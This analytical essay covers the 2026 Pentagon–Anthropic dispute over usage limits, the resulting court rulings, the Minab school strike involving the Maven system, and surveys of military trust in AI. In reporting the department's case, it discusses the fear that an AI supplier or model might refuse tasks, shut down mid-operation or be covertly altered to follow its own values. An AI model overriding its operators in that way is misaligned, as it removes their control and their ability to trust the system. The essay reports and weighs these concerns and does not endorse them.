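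Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His argument is most persuasive when it concerns dependence. If a company declines to sell the army a rifle, the army can buy another, but a company whose model is already part of an operation can disrupt it when there is no time to find a replacement. The appeals court majority took this concern seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority as describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

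Two incidents supported the department's worry. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A crew with 40 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Michael wrote that the question made him wonder whether the company might disable its software.

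The record weakens both examples. The phone call was part of an offer to relax the limits, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Nobody identified any step the company took to stop it. But the episode does show a problem with vague limits. "Mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, so a supplier and a commander could disagree in good faith about whether a task crosses it, possibly during a war.

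The department also argued from democratic principle. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He wanted officials who answer to the public to set the terms of war.

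### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons mainly concerned reliability, and the company did not claim that such weapons would always be wrong. Amodei told Michael that, based on its training and testing, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Language models sometimes act on mistaken judgments, which is more dangerous when they have little supervision.

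On surveillance, the company argued that the law had fallen behind. Much of Americans' protection against surveillance has come from the labour it required. Government agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant, but analysts could study only a few people closely. A model could assemble a profile of everyone in the records, and because each step might be legal, a clause that permits every lawful use would not prevent this.

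Amodei accepted in his public statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable. That offer is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, because a company trying to control what the department did next would not help it leave.

The weakness in Anthropic's position is that it asked the department to accept the company's assessment of its own product. The ban was also fixed, so even if a later model passed realistic tests and both senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, the contract would still forbid a use that the department's own safety process had approved.

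### Who decides, and whether the limits are sound

Someone could agree with Hegseth that officials should decide how the military uses AI, and still agree with Amodei that they were deciding badly. In Feaver's terms, civilians have a right to be wrong, and a supplier has even less standing than a colonel to overrule them. Lin did not dispute this when she rejected the punishment of Anthropic. She wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling did not require it to use Claude.

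The department hardly contested whether the limits were sound, which is a question of evidence. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" in the February meeting and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He appealed instead to the department's authority, saying that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. The limit on autonomous weapons looks reasonable for the models of early 2026, since the department published no test showing that they could do the job. The argument about surveillance is also plausible, but it is an argument for a new law. Congress could write one that binds every supplier, whereas Anthropic's limit no longer applied at the Pentagon once the department stopped using Claude.

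Amodei explained his reasons to an under secretary in writing and to the Secretary in person, whereas the imagery analyst might never reach anyone with authority. The leaders knew about the risk and chose to accept it. That makes their decision more legitimate than most of the neglect that testers complain about, though not necessarily right.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth used two statutes, and different courts review decisions made under each. Both let the department exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor, but they define the risk differently.

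| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A concern in 2010 about foreign attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
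| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, 2 to 1 |

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the first definition. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with that conclusion but applied the second definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so on this reading the company manipulates the product to deny a function. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

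Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She thought that "manipulate" takes its meaning from neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, highlighted her warning that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. That definition would seem to cover software that stops working when a subscription lapses.

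The wording partly supports each side. "Maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress would have required bad motives for the others if it had meant to. On the other hand, no customer would knowingly accept sabotage or hidden functions, while the department had worked under Anthropic's published limits since it began using Claude. Under the majority's reading, the Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but this safeguard did little to constrain him here. Lin found nothing in the record about what alternatives the department had considered, and Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

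The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the statutes do not explain why. Lin required the government to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly, and she found that it had not shown this. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling". The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the government had excluded the company for refusing the clause, not for its advocacy.

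The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, neither of which has much to do with whether Claude would work in battle. The majority was judging only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own systems, and it deferred more to the Secretary on national security. But the two courts also drew different conclusions from the same memorandum, and they disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the department should have heard Anthropic before acting, because nothing showed that the matter was urgent. The majority thought the need for speed justified hearing Anthropic afterwards, and that any error was harmless because Hegseth had since considered and rejected the company's objections.

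After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while Lin's decision protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and with contractors' commercial operations. Both rulings could face years of appeals. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case on October 13, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary although Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

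### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, and said the agreement reflected two principles that the department already recognised in law and policy: no mass surveillance of Americans, and human responsibility for the use of force. In April the technology publication The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose" for classified work. Google's contract reportedly stated that its models should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations.

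These terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's limits, but differ mainly in who has the final say. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that went beyond the law, while the other two accepted wording that largely repeats what the department says it already does. That wording could still be useful if it stays fixed when the department rewrites its policies, and the department was due to rewrite its autonomous weapons directive in September. In a memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, but "appropriate" oversight is as hard to test in a contract as in the directive.

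Amodei also told his staff that the department disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. The comparison with OpenAI cannot show whether he was right, because OpenAI both accepted the clause and avoided a public fight. A better test would be a company friendly to the administration that refused the clause, or a vocal critic that accepted it, but no such case is publicly known.

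The department had ordered the same clause for every supplier, so Anthropic would probably have lost its contract whatever its politics. But the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage lenders, also had to stop using Claude, and a company that sells boots to the Army could not buy it for its accounts department. A contract dispute does not explain those measures, and political hostility explains them much better. By April, according to press reports cited by the federal court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

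### Losing Claude, and what others will say now

Officials gave mixed signals about how much the government needed Claude. Trump wrote "We don't need it", but gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which was reportedly in use in the war with Iran that began the next day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause work that relied on Anthropic's models. Contractors' trade associations told Lin that contracts had been terminated and "workflows thrown into disarray", and that some members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

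Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did Leon Panetta, a Defense Secretary under Obama. Hegseth's view had not changed by September. After the appeals court upheld the designation, he posted, "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

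Some evidence suggests that the case has silenced others, but it is weak. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. The trade associations said their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures discouraged professional debate about catastrophic misuse. All of them had reasons to stress the harm, and the 38 were speaking publicly when they said debate was being discouraged. Staff of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeal, in a personal capacity, while their employers were selling to the Pentagon. But silence is difficult to observe, because an engineer who decides not to mention a weakness leaves no record of that decision.

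The case also gives suppliers reasons to be less open about safety concerns. Anthropic's private emails received courteous replies for months, and the threats came after the dispute reached the newspapers. Other companies may reasonably conclude that they should raise concerns in private, where neither Congress nor the troops who use the product will hear them. The majority's definition discourages openness further, because it does not distinguish between a limit written openly into a contract and one that a company quietly trains into its model. Government lawyers told Lin they feared that Anthropic might "surreptitiously" alter Claude to reflect its own moral views. A company that shared those views but wanted to keep its contract would now have less reason to disclose them.

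## The Iran war, the Minab school strike and warnings from officers, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the day after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American officers planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which ran partly on Claude. That morning US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

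### What Maven proposed and what people checked

As officers planned the campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). AI tools also helped assess strikes afterwards. Claude's role is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly, but worked with Maven and other software to pick out places of interest for intelligence officers.

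People had to vet and approve every target, whether or not software had proposed it. A former senior defence official told the Post that in the usual process someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually one with three stars, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said on March 11 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

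Those people worked largely from records. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an identifying number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. Some entries are years old. Hundreds more locations were added to the target set in the last weeks before the war, and one person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the analysts.

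US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first figure averages one every 86 seconds, although planners had chosen many of the targets in advance. There is no public count of the targets that Maven proposed, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them officers rejected. If officers rejected one in three, their review had a large effect, but if they rejected one in 500, either the proposals were very good or approval had become a formality.

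Maven's main advantage may have been convenience. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee in May that good image recognition is of little use to analysts who are "swiveling between eight disconnected screens". He said the breakthrough was to build the technology around the way people make decisions. A single display saves time, but an officer who sees a symbol, a label and a set of coordinates together may take them for three pieces of evidence when all three come from one database entry.

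### How a school stayed on the target list

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the Minab strike, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their explanation that old intelligence and satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The headline goes further than Bloomberg did, because the Pentagon has published no finding and the officials described AI as one cause among several.

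The building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building then disappeared, three public entrances opened, and somebody painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The Post noted that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

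According to Bloomberg, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site looked different but logged the finding in a system not connected to the military's main intelligence database. CNN's sources described a similar episode, possibly the same one, in which another surveillance system detected that the site had changed but the information did not make it into the database, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, whose officers used it to create the strike coordinates.

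The platform on which officers develop targets also contained alerts about old intelligence. Senior commanders received messages about this before the strike, Common Dreams reported, citing CNN's investigation. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they bypassed the warnings and approved the targets, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

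Maven then included the site in its recommended targets for the first day, Bloomberg reported. Preparing and vetting a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. By Bloomberg's count, Central Command had ten of them before the 2025 cuts and one afterwards. At an hour per target, ten specialists could have checked 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one would have needed almost six months. A specialist who looked at Google Earth might well have noticed the play area. The cuts therefore reduced the chance of catching the mistake, but it might have been missed anyway, because the team had never been large enough to examine every target during a fast campaign.

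### The strike and the number of dead

The school had begun to close because of the war, and many parents had less than half an hour's notice to collect their children. A teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, was in the yard with her preschool class when the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m., according to the Airwars (2026) casualty record. She said a second hit the building less than a minute later. The second missile also struck the prayer room, where staff had moved some pupils for safety. A UN fact-finding mission also counted two cruise missiles, though some reports mention three.

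Death tolls differ, partly because many of the bodies were difficult to identify.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

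The lower figures are probably more accurate. Airwars has a name for everyone in its minimum count, and the prosecutor reduced an earlier official toll of 168 after further investigation. The school taught both boys and girls, although many reports called it a girls' school, and the prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

### What the warnings told people

The analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but apparently none of the people who approved the strike saw the note. The alerts did reach senior commanders, but as far as CNN's reports show, they concerned the age of the intelligence and did not mention a school. Such alerts are easy to dismiss when many of the records on a list are old, because they don't identify the dangerous ones. Still, the remedy was simply to check the old data against recent imagery, as intelligence officers are expected to do, and commanders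 chose not to wait for that.

The record had been wrong since about 2016 and went uncorrected through three changes of administration. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. Ordinary priorities and poorly connected databases are enough to explain the outdated entry. The decision to go ahead despite the alerts is different, because commanders made it in 2026 under an order for a large opening assault, after their Secretary had demanded speed for a year.

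A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had checked the identification. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was spread thin.

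### How much of the blame belongs to the software

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, officials who had examined the possible role of AI told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He did not claim to have seen the inquiry.

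These statements are compatible with Bloomberg's account, which did not suggest that Maven ordered the attack. The false label came from a database that people maintained. Maven could still have contributed, because it allowed officers to prepare targets faster than they could examine them, and because some officers relied on it for a check it was not performing. The second problem is a form of automation bias. A company can be right that its product worked as designed even if its customers misunderstand what the product does.

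A former senior official told the Post that the site had probably been on a target list for years. If so, planners might have struck it without Maven, although perhaps not on the first morning. Only the military's records can show whether Maven's recommendation moved the school up the list.

### The legal question

EconoTimes reported that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime because it was directed at a civilian object. A school, even one beside a naval base, is a protected civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. Hegseth said at a briefing on March 10 that Iran fired missiles from schools, but his office added nothing when the Post asked about the claim.

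An honest mistake is not in itself a war crime. The legal question is what commanders knew and whether they took feasible precautions to verify the target. In the case of General Stanislav Galić, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly but not merely negligently. The alerts matter a great deal under that standard. A commander who trusted a record with no reason to doubt it was at worst careless, but one who knew it was years old, had time to order a new image and went ahead anyway is much harder to defend. The fact that a human made the decision does not help here, because it only establishes who had the duty to check.

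Orenstein (2026) argued in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike published in March, that the law of armed conflict requires militaries to learn from such a failure and reform. To do so, they must find out what happened, but the inquiry has been slow.

### An inquiry without a published result

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. On March 7, Trump said that Iran had hit the school. Two days later he said he did not know enough about it and would accept the inquiry's result. The Associated Press reported that in the summer, after Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, he told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

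The military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target, and analysts finished them for Minab within a week. In the third, analysts, usually at the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage for Minab, according to Cohen. Central Command had also restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although the interviews might have helped officers who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

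CNN's sources attributed this to politics. A year earlier, the agency's third-stage review of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them, and Hegseth later dismissed the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" after Minab and did not want a repeat. A US official replied that an independent inquiry by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. The source disputed that. The official's explanation would account for the missing review, but not for Central Command's decision to withhold useful interviews from other officers.

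The general submitted findings in April. The official told CNN that the delay since then was due to a need to look further into failures going back years. But Bloomberg reported on October 15 that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November 3 midterm elections, and the findings were still unpublished on November 26. Politics therefore seems to explain the handling of the inquiry better than it explains the original error, though the evidence for this comes mainly from anonymous officials.

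The public still does not know who approved the target, how long anyone spent on it, or whether this record had an alert attached. Nor is it clear whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information that it failed to pass on. The published findings may not settle all of these questions, particularly if commanders did not record why they bypassed the alerts.

### Cautions in uniform

Admiral Frank Bradley leads US Special Operations Command, whose units carry out many of the military's riskiest missions. At a special forces conference in Tampa, Florida, in May 2026, he said that troops must be "very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations. He said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would need to be confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI,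 Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reported the remarks.

A Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, responded that the department was working on "functional battlefield tools" to help troops find and strike targets faster. The official did not address Bradley's question of how people would know that a system was accurate enough.

Other members of Bradley's command described a more modest role for AI. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, its senior enlisted member, talked about using it for administrative work. Melissa Johnson, its civilian head of acquisition, said AI was meant to enhance an operator's judgment, not replace it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, told a congressional committee that during the Iran war AI "bots" had turned top secret intelligence into a version with a lower classification within seconds, so that drone operators could use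 it.

Retired officers tend to be blunter. Shanahan, who first ran Project Maven, told the Post that he had argued since its early days that current and accurate data was the biggest challenge. He said that anybody who thought AI would "magically solve the fog and friction of war" was lying. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the chain of decisions leading to a strike. The available evidence suggests that AI supported the decisions behind the Minab strike but did not control them, so limiting AI to a supporting role would not have been enough to protect the school.

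Bradley accepted the mission and asked that the technology work, but open opponents were more critical. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, condemned the war as well as the strike, calling the conflict an "awful, reckless war" and saying that Americans should feel deeply ashamed of the killings. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, complained that Congress had set no clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. He wanted rules before the military fielded more systems.

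The administration uses moral language too. Vice President Vance told an audience at the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, quoted the speech to Congress. Vance's rule sounds stricter than Bradley's but is easier to satisfy. The Minab strike met Vance's standard if a person approved it, but it failed Bradley's, because nobody has suggested that the officers meant to kill schoolchildren.

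Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the public underestimates the military's caution. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian deaths and wrongly identified targets. This helps to explain why officers speak of confidence and judgment. They can use those words to describe what they need from a weapon without opposing the Secretary.

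A concern in this form is easy to agree with, which also makes it easy to ignore. The official could ignore Bradley's point because Bradley had not named an error rate, a test or a use that he would refuse. If he had said that no commander should strike a fixed target without an image from the past 30 days, the Pentagon would have had to adopt the rule, reject it or explain the delay. Such a rule would still be about mission success, so an officer can make a concern hard to avoid without sounding like a critic, but needs to say something that others can check. Doing so in public carries more risk, since a specific rule can look like criticism of the commander who did not follow it.

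Even this may not be enough, since Central Command's appeal to its own accuracy did not save its civilian-protection staff in 2025.

### Congress asks whether approval is enough

Members of Congress had trouble finding out how the military was using AI in the war. Common Dreams reported that in March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Mark Kelly asked Major General Steven Marks about AI targeting and human involvement at a Senate hearing, according to Kelly's office (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*). NOTUS found that even the leaders of the House defence committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran.

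At a hearing on September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, they were concerned that software may produce targets faster than people can confirm the targets are genuine. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, likewise told O'Connor in November that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

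Supporters of the technology usually reply that a person remains involved. Cooper had said so in March, and Representative Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, told NOTUS he was confident of it. Hegseth emphasized competition more. At a Senate hearing on April 30, he defended the use of AI in "targeting cycles", among other things, and said, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

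The witnesses had the better argument, although time is only part of the problem. Suppose three people check a target and each would miss a mistake one time in ten. They will all miss it about one time in 1,000 if they work from separate evidence, but they will probably all miss it if they read the same wrong database entry. A fourth signature will not help then, and an extra hour spent rereading the entry would not help much. At Minab, looking at one recent picture would have helped more than several further approvals.

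The House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the autonomous weapons directive to mission planning, including software that generates target lists. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". But the directive requires only appropriate human judgment, so an approver who trusted the same outdated record might still appear to meet that standard unless the new text also required separate evidence.

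### Central Command tightens its checks

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting for Congress or the inquiry's publication. After the strike, it worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The article summarised a second Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used by civilians or the military. Analysts also receive more open-source information, such as public reports of civilian activity near a target. Staff must follow stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

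These changes directly address the failure at Minab. Open-source material gives analysts separate evidence, and refreshing a target means looking at it again. The software now does roughly the check that some staff wrongly assumed it was doing in February.

The deaths of more than 120 children, which were widely reported and apparently caused by a known weakness, are a likely reason for the changes. A change of government cannot explain them, because the same President, Secretary and commander were in office before and after. Central Command could also make the changes by order, as commanders had when they restricted the Army's Patriot batteries after the second shootdown in 2003.

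But the changes also suited the administration's priorities, because they added AI and expanded Maven's role. In April Colby had proposed restoring about a third of the civilian-protection staff, which would have been slower and more awkward for a leadership that had just cut them. Stricter checks had also become easier to accommodate by the summer. Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon in July that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, so officers were no longer trying to prepare 1,000 strikes for a single day.

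The new software could make people check less. Suppose, as an invented example, that officers used to catch half of all out-of-date records themselves but, now that they trust the software, catch only one in ten of those it misses. If the software catches 90 per cent, the share that gets past both falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If it catches only 40 per cent, the share rises to 54 per cent. Central Command could estimate the real rates by planting records of converted buildings in a practice list and counting how many the software and its users catch.

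Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. He said that without such checks, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Central Command did get some of these features after the Minab strike.

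Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building that has become a school, a person has to send the correction to the agency responsible for the entry, and someone there has to make it. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 also needed the responsible agency to correct the entry.

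## What officers and cadets say about AI when surveyed

Officers who fill in a researcher's questionnaire have less to lose than Admiral Bradley, who knew that reporters and superiors would hear what he said in Tampa. Since 2019, researchers have asked American, Australian and Finnish officers and trainees how they regard AI. The studies are few and mostly small, but some distinguish between trusting the technology and wanting the military to have it, which public remarks tend to blur.

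### How much to leave to the machine

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports the largest and oldest of these surveys. In early 2019, more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy were asked whether they would be willing to deploy on a combat mission alongside robots at each of four levels of independence. Nearly all the trainees were between 18 and 24. The article gives no response rate.

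About 94 per cent of trainees were at least somewhat willing if a human operator controlled all of the robot's functions, and 87 per cent if the robot could carry out some preprogrammed functions on its own. The share fell to 52 per cent when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in a set area. When the robot was lethal and fully autonomous, 42 per cent of navy trainees, 48 per cent of army trainees and 50 per cent of air force trainees were unwilling. Galliott and Wyatt call this a significant majority, but the three figures average about 47 per cent, and the other trainees were willing or unsure.

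Their reasons were mostly practical. More than 86 per cent rated inaccurate targeting as an important risk, compared with 76 per cent for loss of human control and 59 per cent for accountability problems. The word "robot" may have influenced some answers. Twenty-seven trainees did not want to deploy with a machine under complete human control, although the Australian forces already use remotely operated gun turrets.

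In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers much further into their careers. They were students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals, and most were between 36 and 55. He received nearly 100 usable responses but does not report how many officers he invited.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey in which each officer read nine short descriptions of an AI system that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The survey software randomly varied nine features of the system, including its purpose, its precision and the number of civilians it killed. The officer rated each version from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust. The table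 shows his main results, converted back to the five-point scale.

| Change in the description | Effect on average trust |
|---|---|
| From 0–2 civilian deaths to the highest number offered | −1.2 |
| From control shared with a human to full autonomy | −0.4 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.4 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.4 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.3 |
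| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.2 |
| From adoption by Saudi Arabia to adoption by China or Russia | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. One officer wrote that they would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, a position that is far from indifferent but would still permit a great many deaths. Officers trusted the system about equally under American and international oversight, so they seem to have cared more that somebody was regulating it than who it was. Removing rules to speed up adoption may therefore make some officers more reluctant to use the systems they are given.

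Officers were less hostile to autonomy than their written comments suggest. They gave fully autonomous systems an average trust rating of about 3.4, slightly above the midpoint, though one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust dropped below 3 only when civilian deaths were highest. These averages cover peaceful uses as well as strikes, and full autonomy reduced trust further when the system's job was to strike.

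### Younger officers and a test of judgment

Lushenko repeated the experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 American university students training to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets more often, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Experience may teach officers the consequences of misidentifying a target, but the two groups also differ in age, education and familiarity with computers, and the survey cannot separate the effects of these differences.

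*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested what cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, would do when a machine gave them bad advice, which a rating on a scale does not show. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course to take part, offering a small bonus in course points, and 236 (44.6 per cent) did.

In each of ten rounds, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had supposedly undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. They compared the results with those of 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task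 in 2022 and who, like the cadets, were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

The cadets showed less automation bias than the civilians. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

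Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, while these civilians scored only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who cannot identify the aircraft have a good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but probably not differences in effort.

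The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Keeping that answer would count as rejecting the advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516.

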